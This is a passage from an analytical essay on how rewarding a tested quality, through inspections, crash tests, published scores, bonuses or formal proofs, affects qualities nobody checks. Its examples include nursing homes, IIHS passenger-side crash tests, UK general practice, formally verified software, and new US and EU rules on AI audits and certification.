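In the United States, state inspectors visit each nursing home for a few days roughly once a year on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the two big public health insurance programmes. Even an accurate inspection covers only the care given on those days, so care during the other fifty-odd weeks is an uncertified dimension.

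Chen and Dillender's 2025 working paper, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured how staffing at nursing homes changes around inspections. They used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 for over 15,000 homes, nearly every one in the country. For each home, they compared staffing on each of the 30 days before and after the last day of an inspection with staffing on days further away, up to 100 days, adjusting for the home's usual pattern by year, month and day of the week. Inspections fall almost evenly through the year, apart from a dip around holidays, so seasonal changes are unlikely to explain a jump in staffing around an inspection.

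Staff hours began to rise about ten days before the end of an inspection and peaked on its second-to-last day. On that day, nurses in an average home worked a combined 10.2 hours (8%) more than usual, and nurse assistants a combined 6.6 hours (3.4%) more. Hours for all staff rose by 23.6 (5.9%), about a fifth of the difference between a weekday and a weekend.

The homes also reduced their number of patients. On the peak day they admitted 9% fewer, and at the peak for discharges they sent out 4.3% more patients who came back within two weeks. Nearly all of these additional patients went to a hospital and then returned to the same home. Either change raises the ratio of staff to patients without the home hiring more nurses.

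Staff hours dropped to their usual level, or slightly below it, the day after the inspection ended. Admissions and temporary discharges returned to normal just as fast. Vaccination rates, which had also risen, took up to two weeks to fall back, because they dropped only as new patients replaced vaccinated ones.

Some of the extra hours may have gone into dealing with the inspectors, but other patterns suggest the rating was a motive. Staffing rose more in for-profit homes, in homes with poor earlier ratings and in areas with more competition. It also rose more where registered nurses were plentiful, so the ability to respond mattered too. CMS requires the visits to be unannounced, but Chen and Dillender suspect that some homes anticipate them. They could not test this properly because reliable start dates do not exist.

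These results are good evidence that the homes adjust care to the timing of inspections. They are weaker evidence of effort shifting, since hours afterwards fell only slightly below normal. Most of the additional nursing hours came from the homes' own employees, apparently through extra shifts. Residents who were there that week may well have benefited.

The ratings were still informative about quality. To compare homes fairly, Chen and Dillender used the fact that some patients live nearer a high-rated home and others nearer a low-rated one. Admission to a high-rated home was associated with a 90-day death rate that was 0.8 percentage points (5.2%) lower. The association was stronger among homes that raised staffing less for the inspectors. The ratings therefore help to rank homes, but they probably overstate the care that most homes give in an ordinary week, which is a problem for a regulator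 who uses the inspection to decide whether a home meets a fixed minimum.

Homes cited for a specific fault sometimes made lasting improvements in that area. Citations had little effect where the criteria were vaguer and the fines lower. Chen and Dillender found little evidence that citations affected aspects of care they didn't cover.

A proof about a particular neural network has an advantage over this kind of inspection because it is still true in the eleventh month after delivery, as long as the world model still fits. But when the developer retrains the network, the old proof does not apply to the new version, and somebody has to insist on a new proof.

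### What passing can earn

A good inspection benefits a nursing home in several ways. Homes with severely substandard care lose payments from Medicare and Medicaid, which are the main payers for three quarters of residents. The inspection is also the core of a five-star rating that influences where families and hospitals send patients. Homes with faults receive public citations and may be fined, and around 80% of homes received at least one citation in 2019.

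The possible rewards for certifying an AI product affect uncertified care in different ways. Market access is the purest threshold reward, because the regulator or customer either lets the product in or keeps it out. Eligibility for public procurement works the same way unless officials award points for stronger certificates, which makes it closer to pay per unit. A higher price is worth more to a developer with many customers, but each customer still pays it for the same pass. In the threshold example, all three rewards only add to the prize, so they affect the sensors only by making the certificate worth seeking.

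Reputation gives developers a more mixed incentive. A certificate may improve a developer's reputation, but a later sensor failure could damage it, so the developer still has some reason to look after the sensors.

Legal protection works in the opposite direction, because it reduces what the developer loses when uncertified care fails. Suppose the developer must pay damages after a blackout, and each unit of sensor work lowers the expected damages by 0.75. With the same cost function and no certificate, the developer chooses 1.5 units of proof work and 3 of sensor work. A certificate with a bar of 4 and a large enough prize reduces sensor work to 1.75. If the certificate also frees the developer from damages, sensor work falls to 1. The strength of this reward does matter, since protection against only half the damages would leave sensor work at about 1.4.

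### Care that a court cannot verify

Courts can leave the same gap without any certificate. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). Under the negligence rule, someone who causes an accident pays only if they took less care than the court requires. A court can require only the kinds of care it can assess, so a person who meets the standard on those escapes liability and gains nothing in court from being careful in other ways. Shavell's best-known example is how often people do something risky. Courts consider whether a driver drove carefully, but rarely whether the trip was worth making, so the rule gives careful drivers no reason to drive less.

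A negligence standard is therefore also a pass-or-fail prize, where the prize is avoiding damages. If courts judged the grid developer only on its proof and required $t_1 \ge 4$, the developer would choose (4, 1) whether the blackout cost a million pounds or a billion.

Under strict liability, the party that causes the harm pays for it however careful it was. The developer then profits from anything that makes a blackout less likely, including work that no judge could check. Shavell's argument for strict liability is convincing on this point, but it assumes the developer can pay. A blackout across several states could cost far more than a small software company owns, and a company that a smaller blackout would already bankrupt has less reason to prevent the worst ones. Strict liability also requires someone to show that the controller caused the damage.

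The size of the gap depends on what courts can find out, which is often more than a buyer can. After an accident, lawyers can demand logs and emails and question engineers under oath. The investigators of the 2003 blackout found the failed control-room alarm, which a customer inspecting the utility beforehand might never have noticed. A quality that the grid company could not put in a contract may be easy to establish in court. The law discourages this search if it treats a certificate as proof of care, but not if it admits the certificate as one piece of evidence.

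### What AI laws give to those who pass

California's legislators considered the more protective rule and dropped it. An early version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if the product was certified at the time of the injury. The presumption was rebuttable, so a claimant could still have won by showing carelessness over something the certifiers had not examined, but would have had to find the evidence.

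Governor Newsom signed a different bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The state approves the auditors but does not certify AI systems. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

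Failing to comply with a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the performance of an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can therefore cite the audit to a jury but gets no presumption in its favour. The provision refers to the performance of the audit and not its result, so a claimant could presumably cite an unfavourable report in the same way. In the worked example, the law may reduce the 0.75 a little, but nobody will know by how much until courts have decided some cases.

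A companion law that became law on the same day regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit from January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. The law does not protect audited companies from liability.

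AB 1405 requires the report to state the audit's scope and limitations, including matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess and important gaps in the evidence. This is useful, but the requirement does not clearly extend to matters outside the scope. If a developer hired an auditor to examine only its testing procedures, the auditor would not obviously have to mention that nobody had looked at the sensors. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

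Illinois went further and made audits compulsory for the biggest companies. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls SB 315 the first US law to do so. The law, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 2028 each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has substantially complied. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

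The auditor in Illinois judges whether a developer has complied with its own framework and its duties to publish, and does not certify that a model is safe. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A developer that promises less will find the audit easier, although it has to make its promises public and justify any material change.

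The Act's audit provisions give a developer no legal protection for a clean report, so the benefit of passing is mainly avoiding penalties. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the version that went to the governor allowed penalties of up to $3 million per violation, enforceable only by the state attorney general, and gave private citizens no right to sue. The Act's one compliance defence is narrow. A developer can declare that it will follow a designated federal standard instead, and the state then treats it as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets that standard. Failing to meet the standard violates the Act.

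Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The supplier's reward for following them is access to the EU market with less argument about whether the system qualifies. The presumption doesn't cover requirements that the standards leave out.

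AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply is on the Act's high-risk list. The supplier normally assesses such a system's conformity without an outside body, so the buyer may not have a certificate in the sense used here. Article 40 concerns the Act's own requirements and gives the supplier no defence against a claim for damages. A grid company that sued over a blackout could still ask how carefully the supplier had examined the sensors.

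## When effort leaves untested quality and when it improves it

The sign of $k$ determines whether rewarding the proof reduces or increases the sensor work the grid company gets. The company cannot learn that sign by watching the proof, so someone has to measure the quality that goes unrewarded. Researchers have done this for cars, nursing homes, factory work and general practice, and found effects in both directions.

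### One corner of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, crashes new cars into barriers and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side front quarter of a car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The test simulates a car clipping a tree or a utility pole. The barrier misses most of the strong structure at the front, so the passenger compartment has to absorb much more of the energy. Virtually every new model already did well in the older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width.

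According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating when the programme began, and 40% earned a poor one. By the middle of 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to the new test, and nearly three quarters of these then rated good. Drivers seem to have benefited. In police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. This figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the benefit in the crashes that the test imitates is probably larger.

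The small overlap test covered only the driver's side of the car. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings. The passenger's-side ratings are provisional because IIHS did not yet have an official programme for that side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
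| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The engineers also measured intrusion, or how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. Maximum intrusion was greater on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, by 13 inches in the RAV4 and 10 inches in the Rogue. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely. The RAV4's door opened, which in a real crash could let the passenger fall out.

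With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material, or a few more millimetres of it, on the driver's side alone. Neither a buyer nor the institute's engineers could have seen that difference before the crash tests.

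Some of the gap has causes other than makers favouring the tested side. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V are small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals, which the passenger's side lacks, may also brace the driver's footwell. The Encore was almost identical on both sides and missed a good rating only because the dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The makers of three or four of the seven vehicles therefore seem to have favoured the tested side.

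### A side that other countries test

The institute also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned a good rating, and the results differed little from those on the driver's side. So the RAV4 protected its front passenger well in one kind of frontal crash and badly in another.

Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, attributed the result to manufacturers' incentives. They design many models to sell worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate overlap test on that side. A maker who wants good results everywhere therefore has to build both sides well. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested the left side.

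The comparison holds the model, manufacturer and side of the car constant, which most evidence on this subject does not. But the institute checked only two vehicles, and the two tests load different parts of the car. Makers may also build the main front structure alike on both sides for reasons unrelated to foreign tests, and they had been working on moderate overlap since 1995. The result fits Mueller's explanation well but does not rule out these other explanations.

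IIHS defended starting with the driver's side on the grounds that every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged makers to begin there if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This makes sense under equation (7), since a unit of protection is worth more in a seat that is always occupied. But protection on the passenger's side was valuable too, since more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Zuby defended the arrangement only for the short term and hoped makers would bring the two sides level.

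### Worse, or merely no better

None of these results shows that the passenger's side got worse. The study compared the two sides of each car, but effort shifting depends on how the passenger's side compares with what the maker would have built without the test. Toyota's engineers may have taken time away from the passenger's side of the RAV4 to work on the driver's side, or they may have strengthened the driver's side without changing the passenger's side.

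Before 2012, makers had no small overlap test to prepare for on either side, so the first driver's-side results give a rough idea of how passenger's sides would have performed then. Most models rated marginal or poor in those first tests. In 2016, four of the seven small SUVs tested on the passenger's side rated good or acceptable. If this comparison is sound, the untested side had improved on average, which would be a spillover, perhaps because some makers strengthened the whole compartment. Seven vehicles, all picked for good driver's-side ratings, are too few to settle the question.

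The RAV4's passenger side was weaker than it would have been under a test of both sides, since Toyota clearly knew how to build a strong corner. That still fails passengers, but the remedy depends on whether the test took effort away from their side. If it did, IIHS has a reason to give the test less weight. If the passenger side merely stayed as it was, giving the test less weight would reduce drivers' protection somewhat without helping passengers, so it would be better to test both sides.

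IIHS extended its official crash ratings to the passenger's side, and *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* (Schmitz, 2017) reported the first results. Of 13 mid-size cars, 10 rated good, the Volkswagen Jetta acceptable, and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat marginal. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win Top Safety Pick Plus, the institute's highest award. By March 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

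The difference between one good rating in seven and 10 in 13 is weak evidence of the new rule's effect, because the vehicles belong to different classes and a new body structure takes years to design. Some of the 10 probably had sound structures on both sides before anyone checked. The later result is stronger evidence, since nearly every maker did well on the passenger's side once it counted.

### Nursing homes after April 2002

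Unlike the car tests, research on US nursing homes includes measurements of untested quality before and after the reward. In April 2002 CMS, the federal agency responsible for nursing-home inspections, began publishing scores for each home in six states on a few measures, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. It extended the scheme to the whole country in November. Previously, families had only inspection reports, which covered so many items that few people could use them to compare homes.

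Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after CMS began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, scores improved on the published measures and deteriorated on the unpublished ones. Families' choices came to depend on the published scores, so homes were rewarded for improving them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the inputs that go into quality, which makes it unlikely that they were simply saving money on care and suggests that the same staff spread their effort differently.

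Her companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, describes one such test. It covers 5,434 homes that state inspectors visited between January and September 2002. In the six pilot states, some visits took place before April and some after. She compared the change in those states with the change over the same months in states that did not yet publish scores, which removes the effect of anything that affected homes everywhere.

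Some published measures improved. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, against an average of 4.6%, and the share confined to bed also fell. Three others, including the share who needed help with daily activities, did not change significantly. Lu points out that some measures are very hard to improve, since even the best nursing cannot restore movement to a resident who has permanently lost it.

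Meanwhile, inspectors found more faults. They check about 190 items at each home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. By Lu's comparison, homes in the pilot states received about 1.2 more citations per inspection than they otherwise would have. Among citations for items that the published scores did not cover, those in the domain CMS calls quality of care, where most of the published measures belong, hardly changed. The increase came from the domains of quality of life and administration.

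She explains this with Holmström and Milgrom's distinction between unpublished items that share staff work with the published ones, so that improving one helps the other, and items that compete with them for nurses' time. Within quality of care, the two effects may roughly cancel out. In areas further from it, the competition for time outweighs the benefit of shared work. She presents this explanation as tentative, and rightly so, because the cancelling is inferred from a result near zero.

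### Nonprofit homes and professional care

About a fifth of the homes were nonprofit. They had fewer citations to begin with, but Lu found no significant difference between how they and the other homes responded to publication. Nonprofits might have been expected to respond less to the scores, since their owners cannot keep the money saved by skimping on unscored care.

The worked example predicts this. As long as the agent still does some of both tasks, the amount of unrewarded care that the reward displaces depends on $k$ and the size of the reward, not on the taste for the work, $b$. A home with devoted staff starts with better care but can lose just as much of it. A buyer who picks a conscientious developer for the grid controller should therefore expect better sensors, but not necessarily a smaller drop in their quality when the developer takes on a proof.

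Nonprofits that drew more of their revenue from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished items. Their donors may also read the scores, which would strengthen the reward for a good score. The evidence is thin, because only 542 of the 1,035 nonprofits reported their donations.

The main result also warrants caution because it is based on only six states and less than half a year of data after April. Citations depend on what inspectors notice, and inspectors in the pilot states may have looked harder once nursing homes were in the news. Inspections also take place under unusual conditions, since Chen and Dillender found extra staff on duty in inspection weeks. Lu did check several alternative explanations. Citations followed parallel trends in the two groups of states before April, and she found no sign that homes had begun to select healthier residents.

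She also warns against reading the result as an overall loss. If the published measures matter most to residents' health, moving effort toward them could be a good use of limited staff. Neither her result nor a rise in citations is enough to tell whether it is, because that depends on the value of each kind of care, $B_1$ and $B_2$ in equation (7).

### A second study of the same reform

In *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) compared the measures that CMS published for patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay with measures it did not publish. On average, both kinds improved after publication began. Unpublished measures improved especially in homes that had high scores or raised their scores a lot. In low-scoring homes, they stayed the same or got worse.

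Both studies could be right, since they measured unpublished care differently. Werner and colleagues' unpublished measures are clinical, like the published ones, so the same nurses with the same training may well influence both. Lu's increase in citations came from the domains furthest from nursing care, and she too found no deterioration in the domain nearest to it. The two results may therefore describe one pattern, in which better nursing helps less in areas further from the published measures.

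The samples also differ. Lu's 2002 test covers well under half the country's homes over a few months, which is long enough for a home to reassign staff but leaves little time to train them. Short-stay patients need different things from permanent residents. For permanent residents, dull afternoons and lost complaints are part of daily life, and these fall in the domains where Lu found more faults.

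The effect on unpublished care also depends on how a home raises its score. If a home hires another registered nurse, she will watch for pain, which CMS reports publicly, and will also notice infections, which it doesn't. Another home might have its existing aides complete a checklist for one published measure on every shift. Its score may rise just as much, but the aides take that time from other work. A weak home that is short of money and staff is more likely to choose the checklist, which would explain why Werner and colleagues found no gain or a decline among low scorers.

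Average unmeasured effort can then rise even though it falls in some homes. Suppose seven homes in ten have $k = -0.5$ and the other three have $k = 0.5$, and all start at (2, 2). A reward of 1 raises unmeasured effort by 0.67 where the tasks are complements and lowers it by 0.67 where they are substitutes, so the average rises by 0.27. A regulator who looked only at the average would correctly report that the scheme improved unmeasured care overall, but would miss the three homes in ten that neglected it more than before. The published scores would not help to find them, because measured effort would rise by 1.33 in every home.

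In her 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, Lu still listed neglect of undisclosed quality as one of two main concerns about publishing scores. The other was that homes may select patients who will make them look good. She did not propose ending publication, and said that it influences families' choices and so gives homes a motive to improve.

### A factory that counted only output

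Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) came closer to an experiment with workers in Chinese factories than the evidence on these homes and cars, where no one assigned rewards experimentally. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, they introduced bonuses for the quantity a worker produced and hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. Management saw only the quantity. The inspections gave the researchers a record of the quality that no one was paying for, which the grid company lacks.

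How much output rose and quality fell depended on how the factory already paid its workers. The 2013 working paper reports that workers whose base pay was a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers already on a piece rate produced only a little more, and quality did not suffer. The published version describes the trade-off as statistically significant only for the flat-wage group. The evidence comes from 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

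The factory result supports the theory in its clearest case, a single worker with a limited shift and a bonus for speed. The bonus did not lower quality in the piece-rate group, but the worked example suggests this may be because those workers were already neglecting it. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, a flat-wage worker starts at (2, 2), and a reward of 1 moves them to (3.33, 1.33). A worker whose piece rate is already worth 3 starts at (6, 0), and raising the reward to 4 moves them to (7, 0). Output rises by less, and quality cannot fall because the worker already gives it no attention. In a real factory, the floor would be the lowest quality a worker dares to hand in, rather than zero.

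This does not prove that the piece-rate workers had hit such a floor. They may have been more careful people, or their piece rate may have come with better supervision. But researchers who find no damage from a new reward need to check how strong the old rewards were. A developer who already competes hard on price and delivery may have little unrewarded care left for a certificate to displace.

The experiment was also unusual in finding the trade-off. In a 2015 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues contrast their sharp result with those of most earlier studies. Although theory explains why people neglect unrewarded qualities, the neglect has been harder to detect, partly because a quality that can be measured reliably can usually be rewarded too.

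### Doctors' paid and unpaid work

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying general practitioners (family doctors) for meeting published quality targets. This scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, tied up to 25% of a doctor's income to targets such as recording the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. It paid nothing for many other things doctors should do. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) examined whether doctors neglected these other tasks in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*.

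The researchers used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to study 42 activities, 23 paid and 19 unpaid. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what practices did in the first and third years of the scheme. They excluded patients from an unpaid activity if they had another illness for which the same activity was paid. This separates paid from unpaid work more clearly, but it also leaves out one of the most likely places for a spillover.

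In the first year, practices beat the projection on 22 of the 23 paid activities, by up to 38 percentage points. Four of the largest gains came from recording whether patients smoked, which takes a doctor seconds. Taken together, the 19 unpaid activities kept improving at about their old rate. By the third year, paid care had levelled off, though it was still above the projection for 14 activities, and unpaid care had fallen below the projection. Unpaid measurements, such as blood tests, were 5.6 percentage points below it, and the shortfall was significant for seven of the nine.

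Care can improve and still fall short of its earlier trend. In the year to March 2003, before the scheme, practices had a cholesterol reading for 30.7% of patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Four years later they had one for 53.7%, but they would have had one for 63.8% if the earlier trend had continued.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because the scheme began everywhere at once and Doran and colleagues had no untreated practices for comparison. They tested their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and the errors were small. But predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting four, and a measure that has been rising by seven or eight points a year must eventually slow down.

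Results for the paid activities suggest that the projections had become too optimistic. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Across 72 paid indicators with data for the third year, the typical one was only 0.7 points above its earlier trend, and 32 were no better than the trend or worse. Unpaid indicators were typically 1.9 points below. Since even the paid activities had fallen back close to their trend, part of the shortfall in the unpaid ones was probably a general slowing. Ceilings explain some of the slowing in paid care, where many practices were near 100%, but they can't explain it for cholesterol readings, which were at 53.7%.

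So some effort probably shifted, but not much. All 19 unpaid indicators in the later review come from the one study by Doran and colleagues, so the review adds no independent confirmation. It does report that staff in several studies told interviewers the targets drew attention away from unpaid care and from patients' own worries. Yet Ho and colleagues also found reports of what they call halo effects, in which paying doctors to record risk factors or give smoking advice for one group of patients sometimes led them to do more of the same for patients who earned them nothing. Doing a task for one patient seems to make it easier, or more habitual, to do it for the next.

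The scheme's design may have limited the damage. It set 146 targets, partly to prevent doctors from concentrating on too few things, and carried no penalties. Payment for each target also stopped rising at an upper threshold. Most practices passed this threshold for most targets in the first year, after which they had no financial reason to do more on those targets. Doran and colleagues suggest this as one reason paid care stopped improving.

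When the health service later removed payments, recorded quality fell. Among the 31 indicators that lost their payment, the typical one was 12.8 points lower after three years than its trend had predicted. Where the same or similar indicators could be compared, quality fell more when payments were removed than it had risen when they were introduced. Some of the fall must reflect doctors who still did the work but stopped recording it. Ho and colleagues also suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation. If so, the $b$ of the worked example is not a fixed trait, and a reward can leave people less willing to give care they once gave freely. The model does not include this effect, which would make it riskier to try out a certificate for a few years and then drop it.

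### What decides the direction

Spillovers are clearest when the easiest way to raise the rewarded quality is to improve something that the unrewarded quality also depends on. A nurse who learns to assess patients properly can do it for any symptom, and a doctor who gets into the habit of asking about smoking can ask any patient. The gain is largest for tasks similar to the rewarded one, and Lu found none in the quality of life of permanent residents.

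Effort shifts away from unrewarded work when rewarded work uses a scarce resource whose supply does not increase. For the factory workers that resource was time on each piece, and for the nursing homes it was probably nurses' attention, since their other inputs did not fall. Spare capacity therefore matters as much as the nature of the tasks. A strong nursing home can hire staff to raise its scores, while a weak one has to use its existing staff's time. The same contract can make rewarded and unrewarded tasks complements in one organisation and substitutes in another.

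Where tasks share little time, materials or habit, the untested quality may just stay as it was. Work on a tested quality improves an untested one only if applying it there is nearly free. A car maker who has worked out how to reinforce the left corner has most of the knowledge needed for the right one, but the extra steel costs money in every car, so the maker saves by leaving it out if no test covers that side.

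An evaluator's findings depend partly on how long a reward has been in place. General practitioners kept up the work their scheme didn't pay for during the first year, and only then did it begin to lag, so an early review would have found no harm. The nursing-home citations, however, rose within months. If existing rewards were already strong, as they were for the piece-rate workers, a new one may do no visible harm because the harm came earlier.

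Tasks that count as proof work on the grid team's timesheet could either help or hinder the team's examination of its sensors. An engineer who spends a week extending the world model to cover very cold evenings has to study the sensor records from those evenings, and will see which sensors drift. An engineer who spends the week getting a tighter bound out of the checker, for a grid model that nobody has changed, learns nothing about the sensors and has a week less to examine them.

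## Whether failures outside a proof show neglect

For formally verified software, most of the evidence consists of bug reports. A bug report usually identifies the faulty line, but not how much care the developers took over it or how much they would have taken without a proof. Many of the reported bugs are in code that no proof covers. Developers shifting effort toward the verified code would produce that pattern, but so would several other causes.

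### A compiler and three distributed systems

The pattern was already visible in 2011, when Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

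One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that the machine code from its central stages behaves as the C source requires, but the code that first reads the source had no such proof. Yang and colleagues found bugs in that unproved front end. They also found that CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on a number that the processor stores in 16 bits, so the compiler could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. After about six years of processor time, they had found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimizing stages, though they found bugs in the optimizing stages of every other compiler they tested.

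The same tests ran on compilers with and without proofs, so the results are strong evidence that CompCert's proof removed the bugs in the code it covers. Nobody could make that comparison for the front end, because no version of CompCert without a proof exists.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar result in 2017 in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three research systems that coordinate data across several machines, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The builders of these systems wanted to show that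 such proofs were possible, so a rough shim layer is not surprising. They would probably not have built the systems at all without the proofs, so there are no unverified versions to compare them with.

### What else puts bugs outside the boundary

The simplest explanation for failures clustering outside a proof is that the proof worked. Suppose a library has ten bugs, eight in its algorithms and two in the wrappers, the code through which other programs call the algorithms. Proving the algorithms correct removes the eight. The share of bugs in the wrappers rises from 20% to 100%, though the wrappers are no worse than before. If the engineers had also neglected the wrappers to work on the proof, there might be four wrapper bugs instead of two, and the share would still be 100%. To detect neglect, one needs to know how many wrapper bugs the library would have had without the proof.

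Bug counts also depend on earlier testing. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to random testing, points out that whether a new test finds a bug depends as much on how reliable the system already is, and how far earlier testing has hardened it, as on how clever the test is.

Developers may also exclude from a proof the code that is hardest to verify, such as code written for one processor's special instructions. If that code is also the hardest to write correctly, it will have more bugs than the rest whether or not the project has a proof.

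Users may misread the scope of a proof. A company that sees "formally verified" on a library's front page might assume that the proof covers the wrappers and skip its own tests of them. More of the library's bugs then reach working systems, even though the library has no more bugs than before. Developers may also misreport the scope by listing a module as proved when nobody has run its proof. A bug in that module then seems to be one the proof missed, although the proof was never finished.

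Risk compensation can occur even when people know what a proof covers. A reviewer may know that nobody has proved the wrappers correct and still read them less closely because the library as a whole feels safe. In the best-known claim of this kind, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. Later evidence for this is weaker. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence in 2003 that wearing seat belts made people drive worse. Risk compensation among software reviewers is plausible, but that is not enough to assume that it happens or that it is large.

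Effort shifting is plausible because proofs take a lot of work. Donaldson reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof connecting the code to its specification. When its developers added one feature, proving the new version took around a person-year. If the engineers who write the proofs also maintain the wrappers, they may well spend less time on the wrappers.

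Effort shifting and risk compensation both reduce care for the unproved part. Effort shifting begins when the proof work begins, affects the people who do it, and eases if the employer hires more of them. Risk compensation begins when people come to believe in the proof. It can affect reviewers and users who did none of the proof work, and hiring would not stop it.

| Explanation | Care taken over the unproved part | Bugs in the unproved part | A distinguishing sign |
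|---|---|---|---|
| The proof removed the bugs inside | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer bugs inside than in similar unproved code |
| The unproved parts are the hardest | Unchanged | Unchanged, but always many | The same parts fail most in projects without proofs |
| Users misread the scope | Developers' care unchanged, users' care lower | Unchanged, but more reach users | Users rely on properties nobody proved |
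| Developers misreport the scope | Could be anything | Could be any number | Proofs that fail, or never run, when someone repeats them |
| Risk compensation | Lower once people believe in the proof | More | Reviewers who did no proof work also take less care |
| Effort shifting | Lower while the proof takes up staff | More | Care recovers when the team grows |

To identify effort shifting, a researcher would have to show that the unproved part received less testing or review than before the proof work began, or less than similar code in a comparable project without a proof. Both comparisons together are best. Suppose review of the wrappers falls from 40 hours per release to 30 after proof work begins, while in a similar library without proofs it falls from 40 to 38. The proof then plausibly accounts for eight of the ten lost hours. IIHS similarly ruled out differences between car makers by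 running the same crash test on both sides of the same models when its rating covered only the driver's side.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries

The most detailed recent case concerns the software company Cryspen. In *Verification Theatre*, the latest version of which calls the company CE Labs, Kobeissi (2026) examined two of its open-source libraries. Libcrux implements cryptographic algorithms, some with machine-checked proofs, and hpke-rs implements a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. He reports 13 vulnerabilities that verification did not catch. Nine were in unverified code, and he places the other four inside the verification boundary.

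One of the nine bugs affected ordinary users of the messaging app Signal, which regularly replaces the keys in a conversation with new ones designed to withstand quantum computers. Versions of the libcrux code for different hardware ordered the bytes of a number differently, and some messages failed to decrypt. Kobeissi places this bug in unverified code, along with two departures from the official standard in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, which are also meant to resist quantum computers.

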